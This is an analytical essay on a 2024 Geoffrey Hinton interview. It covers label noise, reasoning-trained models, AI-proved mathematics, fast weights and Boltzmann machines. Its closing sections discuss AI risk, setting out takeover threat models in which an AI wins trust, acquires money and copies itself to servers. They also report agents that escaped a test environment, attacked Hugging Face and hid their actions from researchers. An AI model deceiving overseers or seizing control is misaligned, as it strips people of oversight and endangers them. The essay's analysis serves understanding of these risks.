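The 50,000 training images include roughly 5,000 threes. With half the labels wrong, about 2,500 of these threes are labeled "3", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 278. The wrong labels aren't marked, but threes look alike and "3" is by far their most common label, so the network's best prediction for a new three is "3". Even with 80% of the labels wrong, about 1,000 threes have the right label, compared with about 444 for each wrong one. At 90%, all ten labels are equally common, so they carry no information about the digit.

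Guan and colleagues attach a condition that Hinton leaves out of the interview, which is that the result holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". If a teacher labels every seven with a crossbar as a one, the network will learn to do the same. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that the condition can be somewhat looser. Errors may favour particular wrong answers as long as the right one stays the most common by a small margin. Their network still read over 90% of digits correctly after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, when about 11 labels in 101 were right and chance would give 10. But noisier labels require more data. To reach 90%, they needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

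Hinton compares the network to a smart student who dismisses half of what an adviser says as rubbish and ends up smarter than the adviser. The comparison is generous, because an adviser's mistakes are usually related to one another, and so are those in text from the internet, where thousands of people repeat the same misconception. The main method in *Who Said What* is closer to his smart student. Doctors grading photographs of the eye for diabetic damage agreed with one another only 55% of the time, and with their own earlier grades 71%. Guan and colleagues got better results by training the network to predict each of 31 doctors' grades separately and then giving the more reliable doctors more weight.

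The experiment shows that a model can be more accurate than the people it learned from, contrary to a common belief. But every digit already had a right answer that most people know, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can discover something new.

### Letting reasoning correct intuition

Hinton's example of discovery is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought its move 37 in one game must be a mistake and later realised it was brilliant. A program of this kind has an evaluation function, which immediately estimates who is winning, and a slower search, which plays out possible continuations. Suppose the evaluation function gives Black a 60% chance of winning, but the search finds a strong reply for White and lowers this to 35%. Training can then move the evaluation towards 35%, and the program will recognise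 similar dangers without searching.

Hinton thinks people change their intuitions when a chain of reasoning contradicts them. Language models "have to start doing that", he says, by training their raw guesses about the next word on the results of their own reasoning. They would then have more to learn from than what people have written.

AI companies took this direction within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model in January 2025. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This is close to what Hinton proposed, except that it relies on an outside check to determine which solutions are right.

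In another conversation with Hellermark, in May 2026, Hinton went further and suggested that a model could do without new data altogether. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that when a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it can train on the inconsistency. Hinton concluded that language models can get "hugely smarter without a lot more data".

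An inconsistency between two beliefs doesn't show which one is wrong. A model that has learned that all swans are white can reconcile this with a report of a black swan by classifying the bird as something else. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where every game ends with a winner, or in mathematics when a program can check the proof. Mathematics was also Hinton's example of a field where AI can keep making conjectures, testing them and learning from its failures, but he offered no equivalent for history or politics.

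### Has AI become creative?

In 2024 Hinton said creativity comes from seeing analogies between things that seem very different. He expected GPT-4 to become very creative as it got bigger, and eventually "even more creative than people". The best test of this forecast so far has come from mathematics.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that a result took on average about three hours of the computation behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, and most of the others were general proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.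 *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems. Six months earlier Hinton had predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, which now looks too cautious, at least for problems that people have already posed.

Some of the solutions are creative in the way he described. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the "deeply creative" solutions of two problems that "could not be farther apart". Another of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof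 for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impressions that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and is "some alien craziness", though she also found it horribly written. Other results look less inventive, though they resemble plenty of good human mathematics. Before the full Riemann hypothesis was settled, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version, and Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

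Hinton's forecast of creativity has held up, but the reason is less certain. He gave two explanations: that models would become creative as they grew, and that they would have to train their intuitions by reasoning. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, much of which came from reinforcement learning, supports the second. But pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, and OpenAI has released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed, though no lab has reported comparable results from a model that was merely bigger.

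### Fast weights

Hinton says the lack of fast weights now sounds suspicious to him. Fast weights are temporary changes to weights that store recent events and then fade. Most artificial networks have only two timescales, because the activity of the neurons changes with every input and the weights change slowly during training. The brain has many more. In his example, hearing an unexpected word like "cucumber" makes you better at recognising it five minutes later among faint words in noisy headphones. He argues that this memory must be stored in temporary changes to the connections, because the brain doesn't have enough neurons for some of them to keep repeating "cucumber" for five minutes.

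Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues gave a simple rule for this in 2016:

new A = λA + ηhhᵀ

Here h is the list of the neurons' current activities and A is the table of fast weights. For each pair of neurons, the rule multiplies the old fast weight by λ and adds η times the product of their activities. With λ = 0.95 and η = 0.5, two neurons both active at strength 1 raise the fast weight between them from 0 to 0.5. If both are then inactive for ten steps, the weight fades to about 0.3. When part of the pattern for "cucumber" returns, the strengthened connections help fill in the rest.

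Hinton has been attached to this idea for half a century. In 1973 his fellow students in Edinburgh told him that neural networks could never be intelligent because they couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself and later picks up where it left off. He wrote a program that drew capital letters and defined an "I" as a "T" with a stroke across the bottom. To draw the "I", the network had to use the same neurons to draw the "T" and then resume the "I". Fast weights stored what it had been doing. He presented this in his first talk to the research group, and he doesn't think anybody understood it.

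In the interview, Hinton says researchers have neglected fast weights because they are inefficient to compute with. A graphics chip processes many texts at once because they all use the same weights. In the earlier example of 300 texts passing through one layer, the chip can fetch the 2.25 million weights from memory and use each one for every text. If every text has its own fast weights for the whole layer, the chip has to store and fetch 675 million numbers and can use each only once.

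Hinton's statement that "we don't do that" was already too strong in 2024. In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber had shown that linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in transformers, is mathematically a form of fast weights. Engineers have since made the method more efficient by keeping the tables of temporary weights small and processing each text in chunks, so that the chip can again multiply large matrices. In 2025 two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, used refined versions of linear attention in about three quarters of their layers and ordinary attention in the rest. This is still narrower than what Hinton wants, because the temporary weights normally disappear when the text ends.

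### Gradients in the brain and Boltzmann machines

If he were still doing research, Hinton would work on whether the brain does backpropagation, a question he has had for about 30 years. He believes the brain gets gradients somehow, because learning without them is so much worse. A network could instead change one weight at a time and keep the changes that help, but the 2011 network would have needed 4.9 million trials to learn what one backward sweep of backpropagation provides.

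It is hard to see how a brain could use backpropagation, though. In the tiny network described earlier, the gradient for the first weight depended on the value of the second. A real neuron sends its signals one way and has no obvious way to get information about the strength of connections further along. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that this may matter less than it seems, because artificial networks can learn even if the errors travel back through fixed random connections. It is still unknown whether the brain does anything similar.

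Hinton once thought he had the answer. In the 1980s he and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski devised the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching neurons with its own learning rule. The network first runs with data imposed on some of its neurons, and then runs freely. Each weight changes in proportion to

(how often its two neurons are on together with data) − (how often they are on together without it)

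If two neurons are on together 60% of the time with data and 40% without, the weight between them rises. When the two figures match for every pair, learning stops. The rule follows the gradient of how well the network models its data, yet each connection needs information only from the two neurons it joins, so the network doesn't have to send errors backwards. The rule is slow because the network has to run until these averages settle before it can make a good change to the weights.

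About once a month, Hinton or Terry Sejnowski drove the 250 miles between Pittsburgh and Baltimore so they could spend a weekend working on Boltzmann machines. Hinton calls it the most exciting research he has ever done and the work he is proudest of, "even if it's wrong". He now thinks the brain doesn't work this way, and that the learning rule may be hopeless in practice. His view of the learning rule is a little harsh, because the best results on handwritten digits in the dropout paper, an average of 79 errors, came from networks that started out as Boltzmann machines.

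Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics six months after the interview, partly for the Boltzmann machine. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from that December, he says he and Sejnowski had hoped to win the prize in medicine for discovering how the brain works. They had agreed to split the money if only one of them won. Sejnowski refused his half because the award also covered later work, so they used it to set up a prize in his name for young researchers with crazy theories of the brain.

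### Trusting intuition

Asked why some people have better intuitions than others, Hinton says it's partly because "they don't stand for nonsense". He says they have a framework for understanding the world and reject what doesn't fit into it, while people who try to accommodate everything they hear end up with a framework so fuzzy that anything fits into it. He admits that his strategy can lead to religious belief and other fatal flaws, "like my belief in Boltzmann machines". But he thinks people with good intuitions should trust them, and that it doesn't matter what people with bad intuitions do.

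That last step is wrong, because someone with bad intuitions can still defer to people with better ones or run an experiment. Hinton's own stories also count against the advice. He told the Nobel interviewer that a radio programme with his father about continental drift, which he heard as a boy, later helped him persist with neural networks. Geologists had dismissed the theory despite matching fossils and soils on both sides of the Atlantic. They had a strong framework and rejected what didn't fit it, as did the AI researchers who dismissed neural networks. Hinton did the same when he called Sutskever's faith in scale a copout.

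His advice to young researchers in the Nobel Prize interview is better. He tells them to keep an idea that seems right to them, even if everyone else disagrees, until they work out why it is wrong, and to expect that it usually will be. This gives a stubborn researcher a point at which to drop an idea. It also fits how he chooses problems, using intuition only to pick the target and a small program to test the idea. If dropout had failed on the digits, he would have known quickly. But a simulation could not have shown him that the brain is not a Boltzmann machine, because a program can show that a learning rule works but not that neurons use it. The rule's elegance convinced him and Sejnowski that the brain used it.

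Hinton also relies on intuition to choose students. He says Sutskever's talent was obvious, as was that of David MacKay (written "David McKee" in Sana's transcript). MacKay came up to a poster at a conference and asked questions that each showed deep insight into what Hinton's group had done wrong, and after five minutes Hinton offered him a job. Other cases are less clear. Some students are technically strong but not very creative, others are the reverse, and he thinks a lab needs a variety. He also says he was partly lucky, because for decades so few people worked on neural networks that those who did could pick the very best students.

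Hinton doesn't mention anyone he turned away who later did well, and he might not know of any. As a student, he didn't impress his own supervisor, Longuet-Higgins. After more than two years, Longuet-Higgins asked him for help with a program that analysed music, and Hinton suggested a neat solution. Longuet-Higgins asked, "How come you can do this and you can't do anything else?" and then apologised.

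## What Hinton says about the dangers of AI

Hinton chose his research problems out of curiosity rather than for their expected usefulness. He tells Hellermark that scientists ought to do things that help society, but that this is "not how you do your best research". He wanted to know how the brain learns and "sort of failed", but the work produced "some nice engineering" as a side effect. He realised only much more recently that this engineering could do a lot of harm as well as good. The exchange about AI's effects on society takes up just over three of the published 45 minutes.

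### More doctors and killer robots

When asked for the most promising uses of AI, Hinton starts with health care, because people can absorb almost endless amounts of it. He says one old person could keep five doctors busy full time, and he would like everybody to have three of their own. A year later, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he contrasted health care with his niece's job answering letters of complaint to a health service. A chatbot has cut her time per letter from 25 minutes to five, so the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job. If doctors became five times as efficient, people would instead get five times as much health care for the same price. He thinks most jobs are more like his niece's, so greater efficiency would mean fewer workers.

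He also expects new materials for solar panels and superconductors, and a better understanding of how the body works. He has been too optimistic about medicine before, predicting in 2016 that AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images by 2021. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), recorded that May, he admits that he was wrong and says it will take another five to ten years. He explains that medicine is slow to adopt new things and that he overestimated short-term progress.

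Hinton's worry about AI in the Sana interview is "bad actors using them for bad things". He names Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping ("Z" in the transcript) and Donald Trump, and lists killer robots, the manipulation of public opinion and mass surveillance. He doesn't explain how any of these would work, but he did on The Diary of a CEO. Even if they worked as intended, he said, robots that decide for themselves whom to kill would make it easier for big countries to invade small ones, because dead robots cause less protest at home than dead soldiers. Someone could manipulate an election by collecting data on every voter and having an AI write each one the message most likely to keep them at home. Hinton had also just come across a drone that cost less than £200 and could follow him through a wood in Sussex, about two metres behind.

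Hinton has since added cyberattacks and engineered viruses to the list. He is worried enough about cyberattacks that he has spread his family's savings across three Canadian banks. All of these dangers come from people using AI that does what they ask, so making AI perfectly obedient would not reduce them.

### The petition he didn't sign

When Hellermark asks whether slowing the field down would also slow the benefits, Hinton says "absolutely", but he sees little chance of a slowdown. He says that if one country slows down, the others will carry on, and that neither China nor the US is going to slow.

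For the same reason, he hadn't signed the open letter of March 2023 in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought the pause was never going to happen. He now says he maybe should have signed, because "it's often good to ask for things you know you can't get". This is a concession about tactics, since he still expected the letter to fail, and it leaves open whether he would have wanted the pause if he could have had it.

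### What digital minds can do that brains can't

The passage most important to Hinton's fears comes much earlier in the interview, in an answer about computer hardware. In his last couple of years at Google, he tried to run large language models on analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digits. He hoped to use about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of something like a megawatt. He never made it work, but he came to appreciate digital computers.

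Every piece of analog hardware is slightly different, which makes it hard to copy what one machine has learned to another. Suppose a connection set to 0.5 behaves like 0.55 on one chip. Learning will compensate by adjusting other weights. If all the weights are then copied to a second chip, where the same connection behaves like 0.45, those adjustments will be wrong. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, adds that such a machine needs a way to learn without a good model of its own hardware. That rules out ordinary backpropagation, which requires exact knowledge of what the network computed. Brains also differ from one another, so one person's weights would be useless in another's head, and they are lost when that person dies. Hinton calls people mortal in this sense. Digital weights are immortal because anyone who has stored them can build a new computer,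 load them and get exactly the same model.

People can still pass on knowledge, but slowly. One person produces a sentence, and the listener works out how to change their own weights so that they might have said it. Hinton calls this distillation, a term he had already used for neural networks in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), written with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. They trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs.

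These outputs help because they contain more than the right answer. Suppose the large network gives an image scores of 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 0 for "7". The usual conversion to probabilities gives 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0%. The researchers divided all scores by 20 first, which in this example gives 42%, 33% and 25%. The small network can then learn from these probabilities that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. In one test, they trained it only on sevens and eights. After they corrected its bias towards those two answers, it misread just 13.2% of a test set containing all ten digits, most of which were missing from its training images. Human speech is a much less informative kind of distillation, because a listener hears only the word the speaker chose, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

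Digital models that are copies of one another can pool what they learn without distillation, by combining their weights. This is called weight sharing. Suppose a weight is 2.4 in two copies that are reading different texts. Training on the first text would raise it to 2.5, and training on the second would lower it to 2.36. Both copies take the average, 2.43, and continue from there. For one small step of plain gradient descent, this is the same as averaging their gradients, so each copy has learned from both texts after reading only one. The copies have to do this often, because two networks that have trained separately for a long time may use different neurons for the same job, and an average of their weights can then be useless.

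On The Diary of a CEO, Hinton compared how fast people and copies of an AI model share information. He said a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and people are lucky to transfer ten bits a second, whereas copies of a model share trillions of bits a second. He concluded that they are "billions of times better than us at sharing information". By his own figures, they are at least a hundred billion times faster. At ten bits a second, transferring a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 50,000 years.

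A bit of weight change conveys far less useful information than a bit of a well-chosen sentence, though. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that 99.9% of the gradient information that machines exchange in this kind of training is redundant. Even without the redundant part, the machines are ahead by a factor of a hundred million, so Hinton's point still holds. A more serious limit is that his point applies mainly to training. Companies normally freeze a model's weights before they release it, so the copies that customers use don't pool information from their conversations, and AI agents that work together mostly send each other text, as people do.

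### From superiority to alarm

Hinton tells Hellermark, with apparent admiration, that digital systems are "far superior to us in being able to share knowledge". Weeks later, in the conversation that Digital Watch transcribed, he said the same discovery had scared him. For 50 years he had thought that making AI more like the brain would improve it. In early 2023 he realised that digital models had something the brain can never have. He concluded that they were "just a better form of intelligence" and would surpass human intelligence sooner than he had thought.

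Hinton had told much the same story at a panel in October 2023, recorded by the MIT research centre CBMM (2023). There he called it an "epiphany" and suggested that digital intelligence needs too much energy to have evolved, so people had to create it. This change of mind came a year before the Sana interview, in which he made the observation but didn't mention the conclusion he had drawn from it.

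The argument gives a good reason to expect machines that know more than any person, but it doesn't show that they would want anything harmful. Hinton needs another argument for that, and the published interview doesn't contain one.

### What the published interview leaves out

The published version of the interview never mentions AI escaping human control or human extinction, though Hinton had been talking about both for a year. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *Taking control* (2023), saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2024, two months before the recording, he lectured at Oxford on how to keep AI from taking control and wiping out humanity, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024).

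*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, five days after Sana showed the interview in Stockholm. It describes how people could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Someone might deliberately give a system a harmful goal, or developers might do so by accident, because the rewards used in training rarely capture everything they want and the training data never covers every situation. Such a system could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world and exploit security holes in software it helped to write. People might lose control even if the system doesn't scheme. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions will lose to those that don't, and people will gradually hand over control.

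Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want developers to have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to halt development if a system shows worrying abilities. Hinton, one of those colleagues, was calling for these measures while telling Hellermark that nobody would slow down.

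In June 2024, Hinton told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had concentrated on the existential threat since leaving Google because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. The published interview covers only the dangers that he thought needed less explaining. He may have raised the existential threat in a passage that Sana cut, or Hellermark may not have asked about it. Either way, the interview doesn't show that Hinton feared only Putin and killer robots in April 2024.

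### How an obedient machine could turn harmful

The argument Hinton leaves out concerns subgoals, the steps a system sets itself on the way to a goal. In his example, an AI agent that has to get you from Europe to North America will adopt the subgoal of getting you to the airport. An agent that couldn't set subgoals would be of little use. But getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any task. Hinton told Thompson that a system might eventually work out that it could give people what they want without leaving them any control. If it then became a little more interested in itself than in people, "we'd be done for".

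*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a harsher example that Hinton gave in September 2026. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton doesn't think greater intelligence is enough to solve the problem. An AI can understand what people meant and still not care, and he says the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

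By then Hinton could cite a real case. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton notes that their task was to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. This is good evidence that agents can adopt deception as a subgoal that nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the agents were still pursuing an assigned task, and deceiving people to finish a task doesn't show that an agent wants lasting control.

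Hinton doesn't believe that people could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of them, so he thinks researchers have to make sure it never wants to. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer in December 2024 that the only good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He added that this control took a lot of evolution to develop, and that a baby and its mother don't differ much in intelligence.

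### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, an estimate he called "just gut" on The Diary of a CEO. His former postdoctoral researcher Yann LeCun thinks people will always be in control, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton finds both positions extreme and says he doesn't know where the truth lies between them.

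In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive, who had once given Hinton a free graphics card, attacked the estimate on a *New York Times* podcast. He called it "not grounded on science" and added, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

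Huang is right that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction in the coming decades isn't based on a calculation, and Hinton had said so himself. But Huang can't count it as a failed prediction. The estimate implies that people will probably survive, so their survival until 2026 is almost no evidence for or against it. Huang is also wrong that all of Hinton's predictions failed. Hinton got the date wrong for medical images, but his 2024 forecast that AI would become very creative has held up well.

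The bus analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a risk has to be likely to matter, and it works almost as well at 1%. But it doesn't answer Huang's complaint, because a passenger who heard "10%" would want to know where the figure came from. Staying off a bus also means giving up very little, whereas giving up AI would mean losing the extra doctors and new materials that Hinton hopes for. He gave a better defence when he told the Nobel Prize interviewer that nobody has ever dealt with anything more intelligent than people, so anyone who is sure of the outcome is "crazy". That argument supports doing a lot of research on how to control AI, whatever the exact probability.

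### Slowing down after all

Hinton has changed his view of how much time is left more than his estimate of the risk. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people within five to twenty years at 50%, then changed the range to four to nineteen because the estimate was a year old. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating.

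His public appeals also became more urgent. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, much as the Food and Drug Administration ensures that medicines are safe. On 13 October he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures. In November he warned that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). This prediction is less extreme than extinction, but he made it much more confidently, and events could prove it right or wrong far sooner.

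Hinton's position on slowing AI development changed in stages. In June 2025 he still said it wouldn't happen, because of competition between countries and companies. In September 2026 he said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. By then Anthropic had called for slower development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI and SpaceX had backed the call. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not good enough. In November, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down fast. He told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity. He was glad that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but its argument for carrying on in case China gets there first didn't convince him. He said one could work for such a company and hope it wins, or "just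 try and slow everything down anyway".

In April 2024, Hinton saw a call to slow down as, at best, a way to make a political point. Now he seems to want the slowdown itself, though he hasn't said that he expects one. The change makes sense once the discussion includes loss of control. A government that fears only misuse has reason to race, because killer robots would give it an advantage and help it counter the threat from its rival's. But an AI that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it, so building it first would be no protection.
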